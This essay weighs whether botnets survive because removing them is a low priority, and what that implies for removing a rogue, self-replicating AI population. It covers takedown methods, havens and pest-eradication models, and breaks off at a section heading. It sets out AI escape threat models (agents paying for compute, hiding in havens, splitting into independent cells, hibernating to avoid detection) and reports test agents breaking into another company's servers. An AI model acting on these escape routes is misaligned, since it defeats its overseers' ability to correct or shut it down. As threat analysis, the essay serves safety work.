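# Do botnets survive because removing them is a low priority, and would a rogue AI population be removed?

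## What botnets are, how they are removed, and what the dispute is about

A botnet is a network of compromised devices that an operator controls remotely without their owners' consent. The devices may be office computers, home routers, security cameras or television boxes. Police forces, security companies and researchers have been trying to remove botnets since at least 2008, with mixed results, and a fair number of the botnets came back. Some people who worry about AI argue that if the world cannot get rid of fairly simple programs run by criminals, it will not get rid of AI agents that spread with no human in control. Others think botnets have survived mostly because nobody has been willing to spend much on removing them.

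### How a botnet works

An operator first has to get malware (malicious software) onto other people's machines. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes how three botnets of the mid-2010s did this. Dridex, which stole banking passwords, arrived as an attachment to phishing emails and then copied itself to any network drive it could reach. Dorkbot spread through USB sticks, instant messages and spam. A separate program called Upatre installed Dyre, which was also used for bank fraud. Upatre is a "dropper", a program whose only function is to install other malware. Operators also break in through software flaws. In *The Industrialization of Botnets*, Verma, Patel and Dulude report from their work at the security company Trend Micro that botnets now exploit flaws within hours of disclosure.

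In the classic design, an infected device gets its commands from a server whose address is stored in the malware, which makes that server the obvious target to attack. Operators protect it by keeping spare servers in different parts of the world or by changing the servers' network addresses every few minutes. Some build a formula into the malware that generates a new list of domain names each day, so the operator needs to register only one of the next day's names to regain contact. A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server. Its devices pass commands to each other, and each keeps a list of some of the others.

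Botnet operators make money by using the network themselves or renting it out. They steal bank logins, send spam, mine cryptocurrency, extort victims, and flood websites with traffic until the sites fail (a distributed denial-of-service, or DDoS, attack). TechSpot's *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* describes a DDoS attack that reached 11.5 trillion bits per second, a record at the time and enough to fill more than 50,000 home internet connections. In the rental model, called pay-per-install, other criminals pay the operator to put their malware on machines already in the botnet. Costs are low in both cases because the victims supply the hardware, electricity and bandwidth.

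### What a takedown can attack

A takedown is a coordinated action to deprive a botnet's operator of its servers, domains or devices. Defenders can target the operator's control of the botnet, the infected devices, or the people behind it, and most operations combine two of these. In 2015, police arrested one Dridex operator, cut the botnet's communications and ran a campaign to clean victims' machines. In the Dorkbot operation, they cut communications and seized equipment. In the Dyre operation, they made arrests and seizures in Moscow.

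The quickest way to disrupt a botnet is usually to cut off its operator's control. Defenders get a hosting company to switch off the command servers, or they take over the domain names and point them at a sinkhole, a server the defenders run, so that infected devices connect to it instead. A peer-to-peer botnet has no command server, so defenders have to corrupt the lists that infected devices use to find each other. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike did this to the Sality botnet in August 2026. All of these methods leave the malware on the devices, but the operator can no longer send it commands.

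Cleaning the devices is slower, since they belong to thousands or millions of people in many countries, most of whom don't know anything is wrong. Internet providers can warn their customers and antivirus companies can ship an update, but someone still has to act on each machine.

Of a takedown's targets, the botnet's operators matter most to what happens afterwards. Ife and colleagues say the fundamental problem with takedowns is that operators who escape prosecution may revive the botnet and make it sturdier. They also summarise an earlier study in which Edwards and colleagues modelled the spam leaving each internet provider before and after a series of takedowns. Most of the takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks. Operations that included a seizure were the most effective over the long term.

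### Three things "persist" can mean

The six-week figure shows how ambiguous the word "survive" is. Edwards and colleagues measured spam, which could have returned to its old level through the old botnet under its old operator or through a different botnet that had picked up the customers. People who say that botnets persist may be describing any of three situations.

- **The infections remain, but nobody commands them.** VPNFilter was malware that infected routers, and US authorities disrupted it in 2018. Two years later many routers still carried the infection, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against DDoS-for-hire services. Devices in this state are a hazard, because somebody else might find a way in, but they do nothing for the operator who lost them.
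- **The same operators return.** They lose their servers, keep their freedom and their code, and rebuild. The usual example is Emotet. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay on self-copying AI agents, recalls that agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, and that the malware was spreading again within a year.
- **A new botnet takes over the trade.** The old one is gone, but the demand for spam, stolen logins and installs is not, and another supplier meets it. Upatre installed at least half a dozen different families of malware over its life. A criminal who shops in a market like that can change suppliers.

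The available evidence is often not enough to distinguish the last two. Ife and colleagues tracked Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre for a year using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products, and found that the operations continued or moved elsewhere after the takedowns. But they tracked each malware family as a whole, and several independent groups can use the same family, so a recovery in their figures does not identify who put the malware back into circulation.

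### What a rogue AI population would be

A rogue AI population consists of AI agents that keep themselves running and copy themselves with no human in control. (An agent here is a program in which an AI model plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.) Common usage of "rogue" is broader. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) applies it to any AI that acts outside human control or pursues goals that humans did not intend. That would include an agent misbehaving on its own developer's servers, where the developer can switch it off. The dispute is about agents that developers can no longer switch off.

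Researchers call an AI agent's ability to copy and sustain itself without human help "autonomous replication and adaptation". *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a 2024 forum post, describes the basic loop, in which an agent opens an account with a cloud provider, pays for a machine, installs a copy of itself there and starts it. According to the post, if the necessary chip rents for a dollar an hour, a copy must earn at least that much, continuously and without help, to keep running. If copies earn more than that, the population grows exponentially until it runs short of work or machines.

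AI agents differ greatly in how much they must copy to replicate. An agent that takes its own model along must move the model's parameters, roughly a terabyte for a model with 500 billion of them, and then find hardware able to run it. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a much lighter kind of agent, whose identity is stored in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes and which uses a commercial model over the internet to think. Such an agent can copy itself in about a second, but it always needs some model to answer its requests. A provider that refuses those requests hampers the agent but doesn't necessarily stop it, because the agent can switch to another provider or model.

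"Persist" here mainly means that the same operator returns. A botnet's operator is a person somewhere else, so an infected router that has lost contact with that person is close to inert. In a rogue AI population, the software itself is the operator, so there is nobody to arrest, and any copy that still runs, or that something can restart, has everything it needs to rebuild. Leftover infections therefore matter only if they are working copies. Fifty kilobytes of text on a server, with no model that will respond to it, is close to inert, like the disconnected router. Replacement by a different population matters too, particularly if the agents use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, since a person could then start a new population after defenders had removed the first. But that would be a failure to prevent the next release, and the argument from botnets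 is about whether defenders could remove the population already at large.

### The inference and the reply

The question became pressing in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face (Ortutay 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with what he called a "persistent botnet". Several security specialists disputed this prediction when Sabin asked them about it (Sabin 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*).

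Stripped down, the inference runs like this:

1. Botnets survive efforts to remove them.
2. A rogue AI population would resemble a botnet in the respects that let botnets survive.
3. So a rogue AI population would survive efforts to remove it.

*You can't just unplug superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this form. Some malware has stayed connected to its controllers through peer-to-peer links or constantly changing domain names. The essay argues that an AI could use email services or blockchain networks as similar backups, and would switch to another connection if one were cut.

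The low-priority reply accepts that botnets have survived efforts to remove them, but denies that a rogue AI population would therefore survive too. It holds that the efforts against botnets were modest, while a recognised rogue AI population would draw an effort on the scale of national security. Priority here means the money, staff, legal powers and tolerance of side effects that defenders commit to removing a threat. If low priority is a large part of why botnets survive, their survival is weak evidence that rogue AIs would survive a much larger effort. There is some support for the premise about effort. *Zero Botnets*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, holds that governments have abundant resources to use against botnets if they get the right tools and permissions. *Assessing the Aftermath* notes that the speed and success of taking down a malicious site depend heavily on how motivated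 the people requesting it are.

This reply holds only if defenders neglected botnets and more effort would have removed them. Showing neglect is not enough, because a problem can be both neglected and intractable.

Its opponents say that botnets also survive because of limits that remain when priority rises: countries and hosting companies where defenders can neither arrest anyone nor seize a machine, replacements that cost almost nothing, and infected devices that nobody cleans. If those limits are enough to keep a botnet alive, the second step holds however alarmed governments become. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that defenders might shut a model down in one place while it appears in Russia, where they cannot follow. He thinks this is unrealistic at present because the most capable models need huge data centres. Motivated defenders can also fail.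 *Assessing the Aftermath* cites an online harassment forum that recovered within months after technology companies acted quickly and competently against it in late 2022.

Opponents also answer that removal may never become a priority. Agents that quietly earn enough to keep running and break no obvious law might alarm nobody. *How do you shut down an escaped model?* questions whether the administrators of Amazon's cloud would even have the legal right to switch off such an agent if somebody reported it running there.

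The second step also faces an objection unrelated to priority. A botnet runs on its victims' hardware at almost no cost, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that this gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because the companies that sell access to models can watch for the agents and cut them off, and agents that run open-weight models still have to pay for computing. Other differences favour the AI. Kory Daniels of the security company LevelBlue points out in TechTarget's *Protecting your business from rogue bots* that traditional bots carry out predefined actions, while AI agents can assess what they meet and change their approach. Evidence about botnets could therefore make a rogue AI population seem either easier or harder to remove than it would be.

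### Containment and eradication

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as success, so both sides could be right about the same population. Those who expect defenders to win tend to describe containment, which means keeping a population small or harmless without removing all of it. In their account, the agents would live on the fringes, short of money and chips, and their population would shrink whenever it grew large enough to notice. Those who expect defenders to lose tend to describe eradication, which means removing every working copy so that the population cannot regrow. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* argues that complete removal would cost far too much and that a population "only needs to persist in one place to spread again".

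Containing a population of copies is much easier than eradicating it. Suppose there are *N* copies and defenders miss each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The expected number of survivors is *qN*, and the chance that none survive is (1 − *q*)^*N*. With 10,000 copies and a miss rate of one in a thousand, a sweep leaves about ten copies on average, which is excellent containment, but the chance of removing every copy is about 1 in 22,000. With only 100 copies and the same miss rate, that chance is about 90 per cent. Real misses would not be independent, since copies in the same haven would tend to survive together, but eradication is still a realistic aim while a population is small and quickly stops being one as it grows.

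Containment works only while someone maintains it. The copies that survive a sweep are likely to be the ones that were best at hiding. A reader commenting on *Personality Self-Replicators* compares incomplete removal to antibiotic resistance, and concludes that defenders should not start an intervention unless they are reasonably sure of finishing it. Something similar happens when botnet operators rebuild more sturdily after a takedown. How much the surviving copies matter depends on what they can do with the time they have. Ten copies that can barely pay their server bills are a nuisance that defenders could tolerate for years, as they do botnets. But if those copies can improve themselves, or obtain better models as these appear, a sweep that leaves ten of them only delays the problem.

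## The case that botnets survive because few defenders try hard to remove them

Botnets do a great deal of damage, so if they survive because few people try hard to remove them, that lack of effort needs explaining. The usual explanation, which comes from economics, is that the people who could clean an infected device are mostly not the people it harms.

### Who pays for an infection

Suppose a criminal takes over someone's home router and uses it, along with thousands of others, to knock a shop's website offline. The shop loses a day's sales. The router's owner might notice a slow connection, but probably won't. Anderson and Moore compared this to air pollution and traffic congestion in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), because people who connect insecure machines to the internet leave others to bear part of the consequences. They repeat a point the economist Hal Varian made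 in 2000, when a typical virus used infected machines to attack a large company's website. A sensible person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping his own hard disk, but he has little reason to pay $20 to stop one from using his computer to attack Microsoft.

Manufacturers have a different reason to neglect security. Most buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they won't pay more for security, and a company that invests in it can't recover the cost through a higher price. Customers do reward new features and being first to market. Anderson and Moore made this argument about software, but it probably applies to cheap security cameras too.

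Internet providers can often see that a customer's machine is sending spam. For *Economics of Malware*, Van Eeten and Bauer (2008) interviewed 57 professionals at providers, banks, software companies and similar organisations. One medium-sized provider said that phoning a customer about an infected machine cost it €16 on average, and other providers gave similar figures. One large provider contacted about 50 customers a day. A smaller one had 400,000 customers, of whom 600 to 800 had a security problem at any given time. Its security officer said that neither journalists nor customers thought this was much of a problem.

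These sums are small. Phoning all 800 of those customers would cost under €13,000, and phoning the owners of a million infected machines would cost €16 million. A provider that competes on price might be reluctant to pay for calls that mostly benefit other people's networks, but a government that regarded the botnet as a threat to national security could easily afford them. The full cost of removal would be higher, since a phone call does not clean a machine and providers learn of only a fraction of the infections on their networks. Still, someone could understandably conclude from these figures that nobody has really tried.

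The best evidence that providers lack incentives to remove botnets is how they behave when spam hurts their own business. Spammers once set up more than a thousand email accounts at a medium-sized provider in the study. Other networks blacklisted its mail servers, and 30,000 calls came in from customers whose email no longer arrived. The company then spent millions on equipment to monitor its network and blocked port 25, the channel through which infected computers commonly send spam. Blocking the port cost nothing, but the security staff had needed years to get approval because the business side worried about annoying clients. By contrast, a security expert whom van Eeten and Bauer interviewed said that when a blacklist names only one customer's address, the impact on the provider is "exactly zero". A botnet spread thinly across hundreds of providers may therefore never give any of them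 a reason to act.

Van Eeten and Bauer found that every kind of company they studied suffered at least some of the consequences of its own lax security, and that incentives mostly favoured better security, but too weakly. Device owners are sometimes harmed too, since plenty of malware steals their passwords. Many don't know about the malware, but providers reported that customers were often co-operative once somebody explained the problem. If anything, this supports the low-priority case, because informing customers is a task that money and staff can accomplish. But the interviews date from 2007, and the owner of an infected camera has less to notice, and less idea what to do about it, than the owner of an infected computer.

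### How rarely anyone gets arrested

If private parties have little reason to act, the job falls to the police. *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the think tank Third Way, estimated how often American cybercriminals get caught. The FBI received 298,728 complaints of internet crime in 2016. The report found fewer than 1,000 arrests for computer crime in federal, state and local figures combined, or about 0.3 per cent of complaints. If only one victim in six reports the crime, the rate falls to about 0.05 per cent. The FBI's clearance rates for the same year were about 18 per cent for property crime and 46 per cent for violent crime.

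The estimate is rough, as Eoyang and colleagues acknowledge. The arrests are mostly for hacking, while the complaints include many kinds of online fraud. Counting only the 193,700 complaints that they thought could credibly involve a serious attempted breach raises the rate to just under half of one per cent. The comparison with burglary is also a little unfair. One botnet operator, unlike a burglar, can be responsible for a hundred thousand incidents, so a single arrest may matter far more than the ratio suggests. Even so, only very large corrections would bring the rate close to 18 per cent.

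British figures look similar. ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* reports 57 prosecutions from 17,600 recorded cases of hacking, again about 0.3 per cent. According to an official answer published by Parallel Parliament, 992 offences under the Computer Misuse Act reached a first court hearing in the five years to March 2025, or about 200 a year, and one defendant can account for several offences.

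Few people do this work. IT Brief UK's *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (2026) describes a law firm's analysis of official data for England and Wales, in which fraud and computer misuse offences rose by 88 per cent over five years and the police staff assigned to them by 31 per cent. Each full-time staff member had an average of 448 offences to deal with last year, up from about 311 in 2020. These figures imply that roughly 3,250 staff handle nearly 1.5 million offences, which include ordinary fraud as well as computer misuse.

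RPC, the law firm behind the 2019 figures, suggested that the government was concentrating its resources on large attacks that threatened national security. If so, this fits the low-priority reply, since the state has some capacity but uses it against whatever looks most dangerous, which botnets usually don't.

### Why operators gain from staying a nuisance

A botnet operator who does more harm can usually make more money until somebody powerful takes an interest, so operators have a reason to keep the harm below that point. Van Eeten and Bauer observe that malware writers deliberately minimise the effect on the infected machine and often direct their attacks at other targets. Banks also tolerate moderate theft by botnets. In 2008 they found it cheaper to keep malware losses at an acceptable level than to try hard to reduce them, because security measures that made online banking awkward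 would have cost them more than the fraud did.

Criminals have occasionally said something similar in public. In May 2021 a ransomware gang called DarkSide, which encrypted victims' files and demanded money to unlock them, attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the US East Coast. Within days the gang announced that "our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society". Krebs on Security (2021) quotes the rest of the statement, in which DarkSide promised to check each company that its partners wanted to encrypt, to avoid "social consequences in the future". A gang's press release is poor evidence of its motives, and this one was plainly damage control. Still, the gang would have had no reason to issue it unless it thought that causing a fuel shortage was more dangerous than robbing companies quietly.

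If operators generally behave like this, the botnets that last for years are an unrepresentative sample, because they are disproportionately the ones whose operators avoided provoking a serious response. Their long lives indicate how well a botnet survives when few people are trying to remove it.

### The American response to ransomware after 2021

The Colonial Pipeline attack is also the best-documented example of what a government does when it stops tolerating a crime. Ransomware is distinct from botnets, but botnets such as Emotet distributed it on a large scale.

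The Colonial pipeline was shut down for several days. Fuel prices jumped, drivers bought in a panic, and some places ran short. Insurance Journal's *Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attackers Say They Seek Cash, Not Chaos* (2021) reported that the FBI, the Department of Energy and the White House had joined the response, and that a server the gang used had gone down over the weekend. In early June the US Department of Justice (DOJ) raised ransomware investigations to a priority similar to terrorism. Colonial had paid a ransom of nearly $5 million. By mid-June an FBI-led operation had seized $2.3 million of it, according to H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2021), a security briefing for the health sector.

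According to Reuters' *US to give ransomware hacks similar priority as terrorism, official says*, the new priority meant in practice that prosecutors' offices around the country had to send case details and technical information to a task force in Washington. DOJ had normally kept this procedure for a short list of subjects, including national security. The guidance changed who reported to whom, but did not itself supply investigators or money.

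The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Strategy* (2024) reports that the task force, which DOJ had created in April 2021, shortly before the pipeline attack, met twice. The FBI and DOJ's computer crime section led the work instead, largely by reallocating existing resources. The FBI had 104 active ransomware investigations by February 2023, created a second major cybercrime unit devoted to ransomware and malware, and disrupted several large gangs. But DOJ missed its goal of acting on 65 per cent of reported incidents within 72 hours, reaching 39 per cent in the 2022 fiscal year and 47 per cent in 2023. "Acting" generally meant contacting the victim or checking a database. Some federal prosecutors would not share information about their cases with colleagues working on related ones. Officials at the FBI-led centre that coordinated the government's ransomware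 plans in 2021 and 2022 could not identify any disruptive action that had originated there.

This supports the low-priority explanation. In June 2021 the deputy attorney general said that DOJ had "no higher priority" than using every available tool against ransomware and other digital threats. Two meetings and a reshuffle followed, so botnets that never caused a fuel shortage have presumably received less attention. However, the audit also contains evidence for the other side. Most ransomware criminals are in countries that are unwilling or unable to prosecute them, which more meetings in Washington would not have changed. Arrests were so difficult that DOJ shifted towards disrupting the gangs' operations.

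Ransomware also persisted. The research company Chainalysis counted 50 per cent more claimed attacks in 2025 than in 2024, the highest number on record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that total payments fell 8 per cent to $820 million, somewhat below their level in 2020 and 2021. That fall is doubtful, because Chainalysis's first count for 2024 was $813 million and grew to $892 million as it traced more payments, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The first count for 2025 is slightly higher than the first count for 2024.

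Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 28.8 per cent in 2025. The authorities may have contributed, since the FBI gave more than 1,300 decryption keys to victims of one gang, but better backups would have had the same effect, and these figures cannot separate the two. Whatever the cause, the drop made each attack less profitable and led to more attacks, so ransomware was still some way from being removed.

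### Why rogue AI might fare worse than a botnet

Someone who holds the low-priority view can accept all of this and still expect a rogue AI population to do badly, because people who recognised it as hostile would not tolerate it as they tolerate botnets. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a version of this argument in May 2024, replying to the forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. Ngo expects self-replicating agents to live on the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to detect them and shut them down. To remain relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI laboratories improve their models, with far less computing power. A population spending millions of dollars on computing would, he argues, in effect be a large criminal organisation, which people have many ways to detect and suppress.

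The victims of a rogue AI population would also have a stronger incentive to remove it than the victims of a botnet do. The owner of a hijacked router loses almost nothing, but a server that can run a capable model can be rented out for money, so its owner has a reason to notice when somebody else is using it. In that respect, the owner would be more like the blacklisted internet provider than the owners of infected cameras.

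Ngo limits the argument to AIs around or slightly above human ability, and grants that superintelligent ones could overcome all of these obstacles. The argument also depends on governments recognizing the threat, and Ngo's opponents in the debate doubted that they would react in time. A further objection is that rogue agents fall behind only while the laboratories keep advancing, so a government that paused AI development for safety might give the agents a chance to catch up. Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could also throttle rogue agents. That seems right for large populations but is less clear for small ones, because a pause requires controlling a few conspicuous companies, while a complete purge requires finding every copy.

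A more basic difficulty is that rogue agents could fall behind without being removed. An agent two years behind the best models may be harmless to the world at large and still pay its server bills. Ngo compares worrying about rogue agents to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China race to build something far more destructive. On this view rogue agents may be a problem, but always the smaller one. The comparison is reasonable as an argument about relative danger, but it also suggests that a rogue population could persist, since North Korea's weapons have been a high priority for several governments for decades and it still has them. Ngo's argument is a case for containment, and people who cite it to show that a rogue population would disappear are reading too much into it.

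### Would more effort have worked?

Neglect alone does not show that more effort would have worked, and a little notation makes it clear why. Let *f* be the share of a botnet that no amount of effort can reach, perhaps because it sits in a haven. Let *d* be the share of the remainder that survives a given level of effort, so that *d* is close to 1 when defenders do almost nothing and falls towards 0 as they do more. The share that survives overall is then

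*S* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *d*

When effort is low and *d* is 0.9, 90 per cent of a botnet with no unreachable part survives, compared with 90.5 per cent of a botnet with an unreachable 5 per cent. No takedown study could detect that difference. When effort is high and *d* is 0.01, the survival rates are 1 per cent and about 6 per cent, and still more effort would eliminate only the first botnet. So if defenders have neglected botnets, the long record of botnet survival contains almost no information about the unreachable share, *f*. This weakens the original inference from botnets to rogue AI, as the low-priority side intends, but it equally weakens any confident forecast that a large effort would succeed.

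How defenders' efforts combine matters too. Anderson and Moore illustrate a model of Varian's with a medieval city. In a war of attrition, the city's safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. In a siege where each family guards its own stretch of wall, it depends on the laziest family, so adding more families makes the city less safe. Containing a botnet is roughly like the war of attrition, because a few energetic defenders can make up for many idle ones. Eradicating one is more like the siege. Doubling the FBI's budget would raise the total effort, but it would not make the least co-operative hosting company in the least co-operative country do more.

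Several kinds of evidence could help show whether botnets survive because defenders neglect them or because they are hard to remove. One is where the remaining servers and returning operators are after a takedown. Neglect is the problem if they are mostly in places where the police could have acted and didn't, but not if they cluster in havens. Another is a comparison of similar networks with different incentives, such as two internet providers whose customers have the same malware but only one of which has to pay to clean it up.

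The most direct evidence would come from botnets that drew an unusual effort to remove them. But authorities choose their targets, and if they tend to choose botnets they have already infiltrated, their success rate will overstate how well the same effort would work on other botnets. A fair test also has to measure the effort (the staff, money, legal powers and accepted side effects) separately from the outcome. If every failure counts as proof that nobody tried hard enough, the low-priority view cannot be proved wrong. For example, one could say that ransomware survived after Colonial Pipeline because two meetings were never a serious attempt.

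A serious effort to remove botnets also has to measure its results, which governments do not reliably do. DOJ's two official measures of progress against ransomware were how quickly it responded to reports and the number of seizures, which rose from 13 to 15. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that neither measured how effectively the department had disrupted the gangs.

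## The case that havens, scale and cheap replacement defeat any effort

A rogue AI population would outlast any removal effort if *f*, the unreachable share, stayed even slightly above zero and the copies in that share could rebuild the rest. More money and staff would then shrink the population without eliminating it.

### A copy that survives in one place

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, made this argument in May 2024 in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. It concerns a model that can pay for its own computing, copy itself and adapt to avoid detection, and whose parameters somebody has leaked or published. People would already be sharing those parameters on file-sharing networks, where nobody could delete them. If defenders restarted every machine at Amazon and the other big cloud providers, a copy might still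 be hibernating on a home computer. Somebody might also download the model and launch it again, although that would start a new population and not prolong the old one. Switching off the internet would be more thorough, but Segerie thinks that cities would gradually starve, because the world's supply chains depend on it, and that the agent would survive anyway.

Much of the argument depends on the premise that the agent can adapt. An agent assumed to be able to avoid detection and shutdown is, almost by definition, hard to shut down. Segerie is less sure about agents that copy themselves but adapt poorly. Early versions would probably be "very dumb", and society could stop them if they caused enough disruption, though it might handle them no better than it handled Covid. Even for fully adaptive agents, Segerie puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control at 60 per cent.

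Later authors have repeated the conclusion more than they have added evidence for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that a self-copying system could spread across the world's infrastructure and resist shutdown, citing Segerie. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, rates the release of autonomous models "almost impossible" to reverse, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that even a few self-sustaining agents could matter and cites botnets as a precedent, which won't persuade anyone who doubts that botnets are a good guide to rogue AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, is more guarded, saying that such a system "could be difficult to contain" but that researchers had seen AI systems persist only in certain laboratory settings.

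### Independent cells

Some commenters on Segerie's post expected defenders to have an easier time. One argued that defenders could fairly easily stop rogue agents from paying for computing power, even if they couldn't stop the crimes that raised the money. This did not convince Hjalmar Wijk, who does threat modelling at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

Wijk assumed that the agents already have money, and asked what else they would need. They could get processors through intermediaries or from the countries with the laxest rules. In many parts of the world they could probably find data-centre operators who don't ask many questions, and if not, they could set up machines in ordinary office buildings. To avoid the police, they would split into dozens or hundreds of cells. Each cell would have enough skilled labour to work out its own security, so a mistake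 that exposed one would not expose the others. Wijk compared such cells to insurgencies and hacker networks, which seem very hard to eliminate completely even when their opponents spend a great deal.

If the cells are independent, having more of them makes it likelier that at least one survives, just as with scattered copies. With 100 such cells, each with a 1 per cent chance of surviving a campaign, the chance that at least one survives is about 63 per cent. But if the cells share a weakness, so that whatever exposes one exposes them all, that chance is only 1 per cent.

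Copies of one model seem likely to share weaknesses. They would tend to have the same ideas about where to hide and whom to pay, and defenders who had the same model could run it to see what plans it produces. Human insurgents differ from each other much more. They can also get recruits and shelter from sympathetic neighbours, while an AI cell would have to pay for both. Wijk named no insurgencies and gave no figures for how often they are wiped out, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

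Wijk claimed only that rogue AIs of roughly human ability, in a world like that of 2024, might be difficult to shut down completely even with a concerted effort. People sometimes take more than this from the argument. Wijk did not expect rogue agents to get even 5 per cent of the world's processors, and thought that the world could shut them out of most of the supply, with their position worsening over time. Nor did Wijk claim that they could take over or do significant damage, or that they should be a main focus of people's worry. This is quite close to Richard Ngo's picture of agents stuck on the fringes of society, though Ngo sees that position as a reason not to worry much about them, while Wijk doubts that anyone could remove them all.

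### Growth and removal in different places

A simple model shows why one place can matter so much. Suppose that the copies are spread over several places, which could be countries or hosting companies. Place *i* has *N*ᵢ copies, which multiply at a rate *g*ᵢ while defenders remove them at a rate *r*ᵢ:

d*N*ᵢ/d*t* = (*g*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) × *N*ᵢ

The number of copies in that place falls if *r*ᵢ is greater than *g*ᵢ and rises if *r*ᵢ is smaller. The whole population dies out only if removal outpaces growth everywhere, so a very high removal rate in one country does not make up for a low one in another.

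In an invented example, there are 10,000 copies of a rogue AI, of which 9,000 are within reach and 1,000 are in a haven. The number within reach falls by 50 per cent a month. In one version the number in the haven grows by 5 per cent a month, and in the other it falls by 10 per cent a month.

| Month | Reachable copies | Haven grows 5% a month | Total | Haven shrinks 10% a month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
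| 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,125 | 1,158 | 2,283 | 729 | 1,854 |
| 6 | 141 | 1,340 | 1,481 | 531 | 672 |
| 12 | 2 | 1,796 | 1,798 | 282 | 285 |
| 24 | 0 | 3,225 | 3,225 | 80 | 80 |

With a growing haven, the population falls by 85 per cent in six months, which an agency could reasonably announce as a success. But the total reaches its lowest level in the seventh month and then rises, passing 10,000 again after about four years. Extra effort in the reachable places would barely help. If defenders there removed 90 per cent of the copies each month instead of half, the total after six months would be 1,340 instead of 1,481.

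With a shrinking haven, the population instead falls below one copy after about five and a half years, as long as nobody loses interest before then. The outcome therefore depends on a difference of 15 percentage points a month in a haven that began with a tenth of the copies. Someone who expects eradication and someone who thinks it impossible could agree on everything else but that number.

Defenders might change that number without getting into the haven, because they can lower growth as well as raise removal. Copies in the haven may depend on customers, processors or commercial AI models elsewhere, and a copy that can't pay its bills shuts down. Hibernation, however, could help copies survive. A dormant copy doesn't multiply, but it also does nothing that would lead anyone to it, so its growth and removal rates are both about zero. A home device that nobody cleans would be a convenient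 place for one.

People can easily replace removed copies by launching new ones from a published model. Suppose they launch 20 a month and defenders remove half of all copies each month. The population then settles at 20 ÷ 0.5, or 40 copies. If defenders remove 90 per cent a month, it settles at about 22. More effort lowers that number, but the population reaches zero only if the launches stop.

### What pest control suggests about the last few copies

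Ecologists have long tried to remove populations that grow back. Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, list three conditions that eradication requires. Hunters must remove animals faster than the animals replace themselves at every population density, no animals may arrive from elsewhere, and every animal that can breed must be at risk of removal. These are nearly the conditions of the model above, and efforts on continents rarely meet them. Bomford and O'Brien found that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced pest from a continent, despite numerous attempts. In California, officials counted 27 successful eradications of insects, but 15 of those were of the same species of fruit fly.

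On islands, however, eradication usually succeeds. *Invasive species eradication* cites a database of more than 1,550 island attempts, of which 1,081 succeeded. Eradication is therefore achievable where a boundary keeps the species from returning.

The internet looks more like a continent than an island. Bomford and O'Brien describe a comparison of British campaigns that succeeded against muskrats and coypus but failed against mink. Mink breed more slowly than the other two species but travel farther, which suggests that spread matters more than breeding. AI agents could spread very fast. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four machines on three continents, using a different security flaw each time. That model is fairly small, however, and the most capable ones may need specialised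 hardware, so fewer machines could run them.

The condition about every density is also hard to meet. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers about 29 square kilometres, removing the feral goats took 12 years. The last goat took 1,000 days of hunting, and the last five cost $10,000 each. The survivors of each year's cull had learned to avoid hunters and dogs. They also had more food and doubled their birth rate. In the model's terms, *r* fell and *g* rose as the goats became scarce, so a campaign that was succeeding at the start could have stalled near the end.

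Some of this would probably apply to AI agents. The survivors would face less competition for whatever work rogue agents depend on, and a government might lose interest in a problem that looked nearly solved. But searching for software can take less effort than searching for goats. Once defenders can recognise an agent, an automated scan takes about the same effort whether it finds ten copies or ten thousand, at least on machines they can scan.

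Hunters have also found surviving goats by releasing others with radio collars to join the remaining herds. Defenders might do something similar with a captured agent that other agents still trusted. Bomford and O'Brien note that this method fails with feral pigs, which are less sociable. It would presumably fail with Wijk's cells too, since they would have little contact with each other.

Pests arriving from outside may not defeat a control campaign. *Modeling ecological traps for the control of feral pigs* shows that heavy control over a large enough area can also shrink the population beyond it, because animals move into the emptied land and die there. This works best for species that breed slowly. It transfers badly to software, because an agent can copy itself out of a refuge without leaving it, so deleting the copies elsewhere doesn't shrink the population in the refuge.

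### Whether a small remnant could rebuild

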